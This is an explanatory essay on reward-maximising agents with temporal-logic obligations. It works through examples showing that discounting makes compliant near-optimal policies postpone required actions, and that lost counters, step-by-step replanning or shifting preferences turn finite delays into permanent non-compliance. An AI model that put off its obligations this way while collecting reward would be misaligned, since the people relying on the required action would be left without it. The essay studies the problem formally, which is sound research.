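# Why reward-maximising agents postpone what they are required to do

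## What does it mean to require that an agent eventually do something?

A laboratory robot picks up contamination as it works, and the decontamination station charges a fee for every visit. The robot's designer has programmed it to collect as much reward as it can, with the fee counted as a negative reward, and has required it to decontaminate at some point without saying when. If later losses count for less than immediate ones, the robot can reduce its loss by delaying the visit. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, describe a robot of this kind, with two laboratories to visit and two stations that charge different fees.

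The same conflict arises whenever a reward-maximising agent also has an obligation, something it must do at some time, either once or repeatedly, no matter how much reward it gives up. Whether the agent ever does it depends on how "maximise" and "at some time" are defined. The standard definition of "maximise" comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, and that of "at some time" comes from the theory of computer programs.

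### The agent and its score

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each step.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, puts rewards at different times on a common scale by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The discounted value of a way of behaving is the expected sum of all its rewards, weighted this way. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses γ = 0.99 for the discounted reward in all its experiments. With that γ, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If an action earns a reward of 1 only nine times in ten, repeating it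 forever is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. A fee of 10 lowers the discounted value by 10 if the robot pays it at once, by 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 if it pays after a hundred steps, and by about 0.07 if it pays after five hundred.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the odds of each action, from what has happened so far. (Some papers say "strategy".) Policies differ in whether they use chance and in how much they remember. Suppose that a step of work pays the robot 1 and a step of decontamination pays 0:

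- "Always work" is deterministic and needs no memory. It is worth 100.
- "Work with probability 0.99, decontaminate with probability 0.01" is random and also needs no memory. It is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99.
- "Alternate, starting with work" is deterministic, but the robot has to remember what it did last. It is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25.

Some policies fall in between, depending only on the current state and a step counter. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, studied these policies in models with infinitely many states, where the task is to keep returning to a given set of states. They found that the state and counter are not always enough to get near the best achievable probability of success, but that adding one bit of memory is enough.

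When an agent's only objective is discounted reward in a finite MDP, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal, so the agent gains nothing from memory or randomness. But the optimal policy for a requirement on behaviour over time depends, in general, on the history, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*.

The least upper bound on the value of the allowed policies is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If the allowed policies have values of 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on, and none has a value above 100, the least upper bound is 100, whether or not any policy reaches it. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of that bound. With a bound of 100 and ε = 1, every allowed policy with a value of at least 99 is ε-optimal.

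Yang and colleagues measure a policy's shortfall from the value of the optimal policy, which assumes that an optimal policy exists, but there may not be one once an agent has obligations. In *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, Hahn and colleagues instead measure the shortfall from the least upper bound on the values that policies can achieve, so their definition still works when no optimal policy exists.

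### "Never" and "eventually"

People who verify computer programs had to define "at some time" precisely long before anyone attached it to a reward. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of sequences that satisfy a requirement. They then define two kinds of property.

A safety property rules out some bad thing. Formally, if a sequence violates the property, it does so within finitely many steps, and no continuation of those steps satisfies the property. "Never enter the clean laboratory while contaminated" is a safety property. If the robot walks in contaminated at step 40, the first 40 steps are enough to establish the violation, whatever it does afterwards.

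A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. Formally, every finite sequence can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "Eventually decontaminate" is a liveness property because a robot that has worked for a million steps without a decontamination visit can still make one at the next step. A finite record can therefore show that an agent did something it must never do, but not that it failed to do something it must eventually do.

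That last claim applies only when the record is all we have. Lamport, in *Liveness*, a session of his online course on concurrent programs, points out that someone who knows which algorithm produced an execution may well be able to infer that it will never finish. The same holds for agents. An inspector who can read the robot's policy and sees that it amounts to "always work" can conclude without waiting that the robot will never do what is required. A log of the robot's behaviour, however long, is not enough to establish this on its own.

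Requirements that an agent eventually do something are hard to check, but they are needed because requirements that it never do something are too easy to satisfy. Lamport (2025) observes in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. For example, a robot that is switched off satisfies the requirement never to enter the clean laboratory while contaminated.

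Many real requirements are mixtures, for instance "stay out of the clean laboratory until you have decontaminated, and do decontaminate". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the safety half, take the smallest safety property that contains the whole requirement. For the liveness half, take every sequence that satisfies the requirement, together with every sequence that breaks the safety half. The sequences that lie in both halves are exactly the ones that satisfy the requirement. In the example the safety half is the ban on early entry, and what remains is the visit to the station. It follows that an agent which respects the safety half and keeps putting off the rest always has, on paper, some continuation that would satisfy the whole requirement. (On paper, because the definition concerns sequences of states.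 It takes no account of whether the station might close.)

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such requirements. It has "and", "or" and "not", plus a few operators about time. The two that matter most here are G, which means "always", and F, which means "eventually". Yang and colleagues give examples from standard control exercises: G up requires a pole to stay upright on a moving cart, F goal requires a car to reach the top of a hill, and F G up requires a pendulum to swing up at some time and stay up from then on.

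Swapping the two letters gives G F up, which instead requires that at every moment the pendulum is up or will be up later. It may fall any number of times, provided that it always comes back up. G F therefore means "infinitely often". Lamport writes the same thing with a box for "always" and a diamond for "eventually".

F ("eventually") and G F ("infinitely often") both give liveness properties. A single visit to the station satisfies "eventually decontaminate", but no finite record can settle whether the robot satisfies "decontaminate infinitely often", since it might stop after its thousandth visit or start after a thousand steps without visiting.

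The requirement that some event happen infinitely often is called a recurrence objective, or a Büchi objective after the logician J. Richard Büchi. It is the basic case of a much larger family, the ω-regular objectives, which are the requirements on infinite behaviour that a finite automaton can check. The automaton reads the agent's behaviour step by step, and some of its transitions are marked "accepting". The behaviour meets the requirement if the automaton can take accepting transitions infinitely often.

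"Eventually decontaminate" fits this scheme with two automaton states, "waiting" and "done". A visit to the station moves the automaton from "waiting" to "done", where it stays, and every step it takes there is accepting. The automaton therefore takes infinitely many accepting steps exactly when the robot visits the station at least once. Pairing each MDP state with an automaton state gives a new MDP with a plain recurrence objective, and the automaton state in each pair provides the memory the policy needs. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that it meets the objective. If this is 1, the policy meets the objective almost surely.

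### The two-action example

Most of the trouble with postponement already appears in an example with no laboratory in it. At each step an agent chooses a, which pays 1, or b, which pays 0. Neither choice has any effect on what the agent can do later. The obligation comes in two versions:

- choose b at least once (F b);
- choose b infinitely often (G F b).

Hahn and colleagues state the second version in their paper on reward machines and use it again in their paper on decision processes. The first version is a simplification that makes the calculations easier. In the robot example, a is a step of work, b is a step of decontamination, and the fee is the reward of 1 that the robot forgoes. With γ = 0.99, no policy can score more than 100.

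The task is to find the policy with the highest discounted value among those that meet the obligation, though such a policy may not exist. The obligation has to be applied before the reward is maximised, and strategy synthesis problems in the verification literature make this order explicit. For example, in a setting with chance and an opponent, *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* (2015) first keeps only the policies that win almost surely, then looks for the highest reward among them, and accepts an ε-optimal policy where a suitable best one does not exist.

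Here is how some simple policies do:

| Policy | Value at γ = 0.99 | b at least once? | b infinitely often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100 | Never | No |
| b first, then a forever | 99 | Yes, at the first step | No |
| b with probability 0.01 at every step | 99 | Almost surely, at no fixed time | Almost surely, with no limit on the gaps |
| a and b in turn, starting with a | 50.25 | Yes, at the second step | Yes, at every second step |

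The table separates three claims about a policy that are easy to confuse: that it scores near the bound, that it meets the obligation almost surely, and that it meets the obligation by a known date. The two policies in the middle both score 1 short of the ceiling, but under one the agent almost surely chooses b infinitely often, and under the other it chooses b once and never again, so the score isn't enough to tell which policy the agent is following.

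Requiring that something happen "almost surely" also sets no deadline. Under the random policy, the probability that the agent never chooses b in its first hundred choices is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. That probability falls below 1% after 459 choices, but it doesn't reach zero after any finite number of choices. An endless run of a's has probability 0, but it remains possible in the sense that the policy does not rule it out.

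Adding a deadline to a requirement changes what kind of requirement it is. Yang and colleagues call "choose b within the first hundred steps" finitary, because by a fixed step we can tell from the record whether the agent has met it. Lamport remarks that even "within a billion years" makes a safety property, because a billion years of execution is a finite record.

Lamport (1998), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, calls liveness an approximation to the property we really care about: we want the program to stop within a hundred years, but we prove that it stops eventually because a proof with a deadline would need distracting assumptions about timing. His 2025 book adds that working out why a program must finish helps one judge whether it will finish soon enough. This seems a fair defence of omitting the deadline for ordinary programs, since nothing in how they are chosen favours finishing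 late. It carries over less well to an agent whose policy someone has selected for discounted reward, because that agent gains by delaying. At γ = 0.99, a single b reduces the return by 1 if it happens now and by 0.37 if it happens a hundred steps later.

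## Why can there be no best policy that keeps the obligation?

Suppose the agent in the two-action example has to choose b once, and its designer wants the highest-scoring policy that complies. At γ = 0.99, choosing b straight away scores 99, choosing it after two hundred a's scores 99.87, and choosing it after a thousand scores about 99.99996. All of these policies meet the obligation, but adding one more a before the b always improves the score, so there is no best policy that complies.

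Hahn and colleagues, in their paper on reward machines, use this example to prove that an optimal policy may not exist. They take the version that requires infinitely many b's and allow any discount factor γ. Always choosing a is worth 1/(1−γ), and no policy can be worth more. For any tolerance ε > 0, the agent can choose a until it has collected more than 1/(1−γ) − ε, then choose b forever. This policy meets the obligation and comes within ε of 1/(1−γ), so 1/(1−γ) is the least upper bound on the value of the policies that comply. But an agent can collect exactly 1/(1−γ) only by choosing a at every step, which violates the obligation, so no policy that complies is optimal.

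Any policy that meets the obligation falls short of the ceiling, even if it randomises or uses memory. Let T be the number of a's before the first b. If a policy meets the obligation almost surely, T is finite with probability 1, and the policy falls short of the ceiling by at least the expected value of γᵀ. That expected value is positive because γᵀ is positive for every finite T.

A harsher penalty does not produce a best policy either. In their paper on decision processes, Hahn and colleagues restate the example as a promise. With every choice, the agent promises infinitely many b's, and if it breaks the promise it receives the worst possible payoff, whatever reward it has collected. This penalty rules out "always a" but does not change the ranking of the other policies, because an agent that waits a million steps and then chooses b forever has kept its promise.

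### How long the near-optimal policies wait

A designer who can't have the best policy may accept one that scores within ε of the bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the policy has to score at least 99.99. How long the agent waits then depends on what it does afterwards.

If the agent chooses b once after n a's and then returns to a, it loses 0.99ⁿ in reward. This loss is at most 0.01 when n ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2, so to stay within that limit the agent must choose a at least 459 times before choosing b.

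If the agent switches to b for good, as in the proof above, it gives up 0.99ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ + … = 100 × 0.99ⁿ. That is a hundred times as much, so it must wait 917 steps before switching.

A memoryless policy that chooses b with probability p at every step scores 100 × (1 − p). To score at least 99.99, p must be 0.0001 or less, and at p = 0.0001 the first b comes, on average, at step 10,000.

| Tolerance ε | a's before a single b | a's before switching to b for good | Average step of the first b, memoryless policy |
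|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 688 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 917 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 688 | 1,146 | 100,000 |

Each tenfold cut in ε adds about 229 steps to the two deterministic policies and multiplies the memoryless policy's wait by ten. The memoryless policy does so badly because it can't delay its b's until they lose little reward. It is as likely to choose b at the first step, where b loses 1, as at the thousandth, so it must make b rare at every step. A policy that switches to b permanently, with a fixed probability at each step, does worse still. An early switch loses nearly the whole 100, so to keep its expected loss within 0.01, its switching probability can be only about one in a million.

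Meeting the obligation infinitely often lowers an agent's score only slightly more than meeting it once. An agent that forever repeats a cycle of 460 a's and one b loses about 0.0099 in total, which is still within tolerance, and about 99% of that loss comes from the first b. The score depends much more on when the first b happens than on how many follow.

A tolerance of 0.01 requires delay rather than merely permitting it. Suppose a policy has probability q of choosing b in its first hundred choices. Choosing b there loses at least 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 in discounted reward, so the policy's expected loss is at least 0.37q. To keep that loss within 0.01, q can't exceed about 2.7%. A designer who insists on a return of 99.99 is in effect asking for an agent that almost certainly does nothing about its obligation for the first hundred steps.

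A more patient agent must wait longer. For a single b and ε = 0.01, the wait is 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. A patient agent gains less from each step of delay, but the loss takes longer to fall below ε.

### Where the sequence of policies leads

We can number the policies by how long they wait, so that policy n chooses a for n steps, then b once, then a again. At step 5,000, for example, every policy from number 5,000 onwards chooses a. The same is true of any other step if n is large enough, so the limit of the sequence is "always a".

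As n grows, the values of the policies, 100 − 0.99ⁿ, approach 100, which is the value of the limit, "always a". Every policy in the sequence meets the obligation with probability 1, because it postpones it for only a finite time, but the limit postpones it indefinitely and meets it with probability 0. Two policies that agree for a very long time must have nearly the same discounted value, because discounting makes whatever happens afterwards negligible. But whether an agent ever does something can depend entirely on what happens afterwards.

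(An agent that really follows policy 459 does choose b on schedule. An agent that works out its policy afresh at each step is another matter, which the next section takes up.)

### The general result

Little of this depends on there being only two actions. Take any finite MDP with rewards between Rmin and Rmax, and pair its state with the automaton's as in the previous section. Let V\* be the highest value available when only reward counts, and let π\* be a policy that attains it. The one substantial assumption is that the agent can still meet the obligation almost surely after every history that π\* can produce.

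Now build a policy πₙ that follows π\* for n steps and then switches to a policy that meets the obligation almost surely. To see how much reward this loses, compare πₙ with π\*:

1. For the first n steps the two policies behave identically, so they collect the same expected reward.
2. After that, π\* collects at most Rmax per step and πₙ collects at least Rmin.
3. The gap at each later step is therefore at most Rmax − Rmin, with weights γⁿ, γⁿ⁺¹ and so on. These weights add up to γⁿ/(1−γ).

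So πₙ loses at most γⁿ(Rmax − Rmin)/(1−γ). In the two-action example this bound is 100 × 0.99ⁿ, exactly what the agent loses by switching to b permanently, so no smaller bound would hold in general.

As n grows, the loss shrinks to zero, so policies that keep the obligation can come arbitrarily close to V\*. No policy can exceed V\*, so the least upper bound on value is V\* with or without the obligation.

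So a best policy among those that keep the obligation would have to be worth V\*, making it optimal for reward alone. Such a policy exists exactly when some reward-optimal policy keeps the obligation. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* reaches the same criterion for games. From states where the system can win almost surely, an almost-surely winning strategy is the best among such strategies if and only if it is also optimal for reward alone.

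The word "some" in the criterion matters when there are ties. If b also gave a reward of 1, always choosing a would be optimal and would break the obligation, but alternating a and b would also be optimal and would keep it, so there would be a best policy that keeps the obligation. *Quantitative Fair Simulation Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2014) gives a subtler case, in which a player tries to minimise its costs against an opponent, with a discount factor of 1/2. In each round the opponent may offer the player a rebate of 1, but the player breaks its requirement if it accepts rebates infinitely often. The player can leave the game for good at a cost of 2.

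If the player always stays, the opponent can make it break the requirement. If it leaves at once, it loses 1 after discounting, with no rebate to offset the loss. Its best policy is to stay until the first rebate arrives and leave at the next step, when the loss of 2 from leaving, discounted once more, exactly cancels the rebate. This achieves the game's best value of 0, but the player has to remember whether a rebate has come. Someone who considered only memoryless policies would wrongly conclude that no best policy exists.

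The proof also assumes that the agent can always still comply. Suppose instead that the robot's decontamination station closes for good with probability 0.001 at each step. Every delay then lowers the chance that the robot ever decontaminates, and the proof no longer applies. If the robot must maximise that chance before it considers reward, it must go to the station at once. The non-existence result therefore concerns obligations where the agent's chance of complying stays at 1 however long it delays, which is quite a strong condition for a real decontamination station.

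### Why "never" doesn't cause the same trouble

A safety requirement can reduce the reward an agent can earn, but a best policy still exists. Suppose the agent in the two-action example may never choose a three times in a row. We can enforce this by giving the MDP three states, which count how many a's the agent has just chosen (none, one or two), and deleting action a from the third. The result is a smaller, ordinary MDP in which the agent only has to maximise reward.

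A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and one of them is optimal for discounted reward, so we can find a best policy by comparing their values. Here the best policy repeats a, a, b and has value (1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99³) ≈ 67. The ban lowers the best value from 100 to about 67, but a policy still attains it.

Hahn and colleagues begin their calculation of near-optimal policies by removing every action that would reduce the chance of meeting the obligation. They note that this step removes no actions in the example where the obligation is "choose b infinitely often". Choosing a is harmless at step 1 and at step 1,000,000, because b can always come later. The agent breaks the obligation only by choosing a forever, not by any single choice.

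The finite list of deterministic memoryless policies does not help here either. The example has a single state, so there are only two such policies. "Always a" breaks the obligation, and "always b" keeps it but is worth 0. The policies with values near 100 all use a counter or chance, and there are infinitely many of them.

The definitions of safety and liveness explain the difference. If every behaviour in a sequence respects a safety requirement and the sequence settles, step by step, on a limit, then the limit respects it too. Otherwise the violation would show by some finite step, and every behaviour in the sequence that matches the limit up to that step would also break the requirement. Behaviours that meet a liveness requirement can settle on a limit that doesn't meet it, as the sequence above did. Every finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that meets a liveness requirement.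 The agent can therefore imitate the unconstrained optimum for any finite number of steps before it complies, which is why the requirement doesn't change the bound in the example.

A requirement with both a safety half and a liveness half combines the two effects. Add a third action, c, which gives a reward of 2 per step but, once chosen, is the only action available from then on. For reward alone, "always c" is best, with a value of 200. An agent that must choose b infinitely often can never choose c, and this safety half of the obligation alone lowers the least upper bound to 100. Without c, the original example remains, and the liveness half of the obligation leaves it with no best policy.

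### Where the result comes from

Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues (2022) give a two-state version in *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals*. State s₀ has a negative reward and s₁ a positive one, the agent can move freely between them, and it must visit s₀ infinitely often. They observe that no strategy both maximises the discounted reward and meets this requirement. The example has the same structure as the two-action one, with "go to s₁" as a and "go to s₀" as b. If the rewards are −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a visit to s₀ after n steps lowers the discounted reward by 2 × 0.99ⁿ, so the agent must wait at least 528 steps before its first visit to stay within 0.01 of the bound.

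Bansal and colleagues credit the point to *Quantitative fair simulation games*, a 2017 journal article by Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues. The 2014 technical report of the same title contains a proof and an explicit example with two positions, A and B. A player trying to minimise cost can loop at A at no cost or move to B, where each loop costs 1 and the player can't return to A. The player is required to visit B infinitely often. With a discount factor of 1/2, each extra round at A halves the total cost. The player can therefore bring the cost as close to 0 as they like, but every play that meets the requirement has a cost above 0.

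The proof in the report is essentially the one given above. The player follows a cost-optimal strategy for k rounds and then switches to one that meets the requirement, which loses at most 2Wγᵏ/(1−γ), where W is the largest absolute cost. (Costs run from −W to W, so 2W is the range Rmax − Rmin.) Because the setting is a game, Chatterjee and colleagues also consider which player may lack a best strategy. If only the cost-minimising player has a requirement to meet, that player may have no best strategy, but the opponent always has a memoryless one. If both players have to visit certain positions infinitely often, either may lack a best strategy.

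A repair problem can also lack an optimal strategy. *Optimal Repair For Omega-regular Properties* (2022) deals with machines that rewrite a sequence, at a cost, so that it satisfies a requirement on infinite behaviour. In its example, cycling at one vertex forever gives the minimum discounted cost of 1, but the requirement demands a visit to another vertex. Cycling long enough before moving brings the cost arbitrarily close to 1, though no strategy that meets the requirement achieves exactly 1.

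Discounting is the main cause in all these examples, and replacing it with another measure can restore an optimal policy. If the two-action agent is scored by its average reward per step over the long run, it can choose b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This policy is optimal because it chooses b infinitely often, but so sparsely that the average is still 1. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that games scored by averages in general have optimal strategies under such requirements, though these may need infinite memory. This may not be much of an improvement, because the gaps between the b's in the agent's policy double forever.

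An optimum can also go missing without any discounting, if the requirement has to hold on every possible execution, including those with probability 0. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, describe a controller that can keep tossing a coin until it succeeds but must not go on tossing forever. With at most N tosses it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. It always gains by allowing itself one more toss, and it can't reach 1, because on the run where every toss fails it has to give up at some point. (If the ban on endless tossing only had to hold almost surely, the controller could toss until it succeeded, and the problem would vanish.)

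Yamauchi and Tei then change one detail so that an opponent lets the first attempt succeed. The bound is still 1, but now a single attempt reaches it. One therefore cannot tell from the bound's value whether any policy reaches it. In the games they study, deciding whether a best controller exists appears to be computationally harder than deciding whether some controller can meet a given target.

Bansal and colleagues avoid the missing optimum by having the designer set a threshold. The algorithm then looks for a strategy that satisfies the requirement and scores at least that much. Such a strategy may well exist even when no best one does, but the designer still has to choose the threshold sensibly. In the two-action example, an agent that chooses b at once meets a threshold of 99. A threshold of 99.99 requires the long waits shown in the table, and no policy that keeps the obligation can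 meet a threshold of 100.

### The splurge and the wine

Economists and philosophers have found a similar problem in settings without automata. The economist Tjalling Koopmans described an indefinitely postponed splurge, in which a society can always do better by investing for longer and consuming later. In a simple version, savings grow by 5% a year and nobody minds waiting. A splurge in year 10 is worth about 1.63 times as much as one today, and a splurge in year 11 is worth even more. Any plan that includes the splurge can be improved by delaying it, so a society that always follows this reasoning never consumes anything.

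In the philosopher John Pollock's version, someone who will live forever owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whatever day the owner opens it, opening it a day later would have been better, but never opening it is worse than opening it on any day.

As in the two-action example, later is always better, but never is either forbidden or worthless. Waiting improves the prize in these two cases, whereas it reduces how much reward the agent with an obligation loses, so discounting has opposite effects. If the wine's quality after t days is 1 + t and the owner discounts at γ = 0.99 per day, the best time to open it is after 98 or 99 days, which tie. Without discounting, there would be no best day. In the two-action example without discounting, a single b loses the agent 1 whenever it happens, so the agent has no reason to put it off.

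The two cases also differ in what happens if the delay never ends. An owner who never opens the bottle gets nothing, so they have their own reason to open it eventually, even if no particular day stands out. The agent gets the highest reward of all by never choosing b, and any loss from its delay falls on whoever needed it to choose b.

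## How does a delay that was meant to end become permanent?

An agent that chooses a 917 times and then switches permanently to b meets its obligation at step 918. To do this, it must follow the same policy for all 918 steps. Before it finishes, it may lose count, replan, change its preferences, or hand the task to a successor, and any of these can make a finite delay indefinite.

### Lost memory

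To wait and then act, an agent has to know how long it has waited. The two-action example has a single state, so the agent observes the same thing at step 918 as at step 1 and has to keep the count in memory. Two deterministic policies need no memory, but only one of them, "always a", scores close to the bound, and it never meets the obligation.

A little memory may not be enough. Suppose the agent's memory can hold k different values and its policy is deterministic. Each value then leads to a fixed next value, so the agent passes through every value it will ever reach within k steps. If it has not chosen b by then, it never will. With 8 bits of memory, k is 256, and a first b within 256 steps loses at least 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.077. No deterministic policy with 8 bits can therefore keep the obligation and stay within a tolerance of 0.01. Nine bits are enough for a single b, because the agent needs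 460 values to count up to and including the b, and one more to record that it is done.

An agent can also lose memory that it once had. Suppose the laboratory robot plans to decontaminate after 917 steps, but it reboots every 500 steps and each reboot resets its counter to zero. It never decontaminates, although its program contains an instruction to do so. If the reboots instead come at random, with probability 0.01 at each step, the robot will almost surely get through 917 steps in a row without one eventually, but this takes about a million steps on average.

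Here the agent waits because of discounting, but losing count also makes the delay permanent when rewards aren't discounted. Under long-run average reward, the policy that keeps doubling the gaps between b's also needs a counter. Without one, "always a" is again the only deterministic policy that achieves the best average.

One repair is to store the count where a reboot can't erase it. Another is to have the policy choose b with a small fixed probability at every step, which requires no count.

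### Replanning

Now suppose the agent has perfect memory but reconsiders its plan at every step. Each time, it looks for deterministic plans that eventually switch to b for good and come within 0.01 of the best reward available from that step on. It then adopts the one that switches soonest.

At step 1 this plan is 917 a's followed by b's, so the agent chooses a. At step 2 the same calculation gives a plan with 917 more a's. After a thousand steps, its first planned b is still 917 steps away. The agent never meets its obligation, although every plan it adopts would. It also collects 100, slightly more than any of its plans would have earned, so it has no reward incentive to stop replanning.

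The agent's preferences don't change during any of this. What changes is the step from which it measures its loss:

| a's already chosen | Loss from switching to b now, measured from now | The same loss, measured from step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 459 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 917 | 100 | 0.0099 |

If the agent measures its loss from the present, switching now always loses 100, so it always has to wait another 917 steps. If it measures the loss from step 1 instead, the loss shrinks as it waits and is within the tolerance after 917 a's, so an agent that takes the earliest acceptable date switches at step 918.

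It does have to take the earliest date, because the tolerance permits any longer wait too.

Holding to the first plan also ends the delay, provided that the agent remembers the plan. The agent may even replan, if it does so rarely enough. If it carries out 918 steps of each plan before making the next, it chooses b at the last of those steps and so chooses b infinitely often. If it carries out only 917, it never chooses b at all. (A controller that replans at every step can instead require each new plan to make progress on the last, a condition that a later section takes up.)

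When the loss is measured afresh from every step, a deterministic policy that ever chooses b cannot stay within 0.01, because the agent loses at least 1 at the step where it chooses b. The random policy, which chooses b with probability 0.0001 at every step, has an expected loss of 0.01 from any step. An agent that replans can therefore adopt the same policy again each time, and it will almost surely choose b, provided it acts on the result of each draw. If it replans after a draw has come up b but before carrying it out, it can keep drawing forever.

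Replanning can cause permanent delay even without discounting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, while the agent loses a fixed amount of utility per step maintaining it. If the reservoir starts at 2 and the agent loses 1 per step, emptying it after ten steps yields 2,048 − 10 = 2,038, and after eleven steps 4,096 − 11 = 4,085. An agent that only compares emptying it now with emptying it later always waits, so it loses utility to maintenance forever and gets nothing in return. Discounting prevents this only if it cancels the doubling, which requires a discount factor γ of 0.5 or less.

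Casper also gives a gambling version. A player starts with $2 and may quit or flip a fair coin at each turn. Heads multiplies the winnings by some number greater than 2, say 3, while tails on turn k wipes them out and costs the player k dollars. The first flip is worth (6 − 1)/2 = $2.50 on average, more than the $2 from quitting, and flipping looks better than quitting at every later turn too. A player who decides afresh at each turn therefore never quits, almost surely flips tails eventually, and loses $2 on average. A player who commits to quitting after ten heads has an expected gain of about $113, nearly all of it from a 1-in-1,024 chance of a very large prize. No number of heads is the best one to stop at, but any such plan is worth something only if the player does stop.

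Casper relates such behaviour to the value functions used in many reinforcement learning methods, which count only present and future reward. He contrasts these methods with ones that score a policy as a whole, including rewards already collected. In an ordinary decision problem with a constant discount factor, an agent with an exactly optimal plan has no reason to depart from it later, so the choice between the two kinds of method makes no difference. It matters for the two-action agent because no exactly optimal plan keeps the obligation, and the agent has to apply a tolerance measured from some starting point.

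### Changing preferences

People who put things off often disagree with their earlier selves. In Schwarz's *Rational procrastination*, Professor Procrastinate has an important phone call to make but values present pleasure above future pleasure. He decides to play a computer game now and call in the afternoon. In the afternoon, he still values present pleasure more, so he puts the call off again.

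Pitis (2023) gives a numerical example called the "Procrastinator's Peril" in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

| Plan | Value today |
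|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. We can see why by starting with the plan to work forever and swapping one day of work for play. Swapping today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.20. Swapping tomorrow gains 0.25 and loses 0.27, a net loss of 0.02, and for the day after tomorrow the net loss is about 0.12. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the next day the same calculation applies, and playing again offers a net gain of 0.20. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

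This reversal needs discounting, but a single constant discount factor can't produce it. If work and play both had a discount factor of 0.9, replacing work with play t days from now would gain (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.9ᵗ. That is positive for every t, so the agent would plan from the start to play forever. If play were worth only 0.2, the change would be negative for every t, and the agent would work from the first day. Letting a day pass multiplies the value of everything still to come by the same factor, so it can't change which option is better. The two-action agent has a constant discount factor, so its preference doesn't reverse when tomorrow arrives. At every step, it prefers a later b to an earlier one.

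Pitis proves a general version. Suppose that an agent combines several objectives, that its choices under uncertainty satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Suppose also that it ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow. If these rankings depend only on the current state and what follows, all the objectives must have the same discount factor. An agent whose objectives have different discount factors can satisfy the other conditions only by taking its history into account.

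Pitis's remedy carries that history forward as one extra number, a weight, for each objective. After the first day, the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. A second day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned. This remedy depends on memory too, because an agent that lost its weights would go back to playing.

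The drawback is that the agent's preferences on the first day then determine everything it does afterwards, which Pitis thinks is a poor way to run a long-lived agent. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, so that the agent plays once every N steps and works the rest of the time. Another, "historical discounting", gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. Pitis tests it on an agent whose preferences shift, over ten steps, towards playing only once every ten steps. With no weight on past preferences, the agent plays for five steps before settling into that pattern, and the outcome is worth 2.635 by its initial preferences. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, it plays once, works for fourteen steps and then settles into the pattern, for a value of 3.105. Following the first plan forever would give 3.200, so historical discounting keeps most of the benefit of permanent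 commitment.

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied a similar conflict in people in their paper "Doing It Now or Later". *Getting rational now or later*, a summary of their work, explains that procrastination arises when a task is unpleasant to do but brings benefits later. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to follow their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee that they won't.

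Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort, each day of delay loses 4 units of future benefit, and a person counts everything after today at half its value. If they do the chore today, the effort and lost benefit total 10. From today, the total appears to be (10 + 4)/2 = 7 if they do it tomorrow, (10 + 8)/2 = 9 in two days, and (10 + 12)/2 = 11 in three days.

A naive person puts off a chore because tomorrow seems the best day to do it. The same calculation applies the next day, so the chore never gets done, even though the person always plans to do it the following day. A sophisticated person considers when they would actually do it if they waited. They would accept a delay of one or two days, but would rather do the chore now than wait three. If they follow a fixed rule and predict their own behaviour correctly, they may still delay, but they do the chore within three days.

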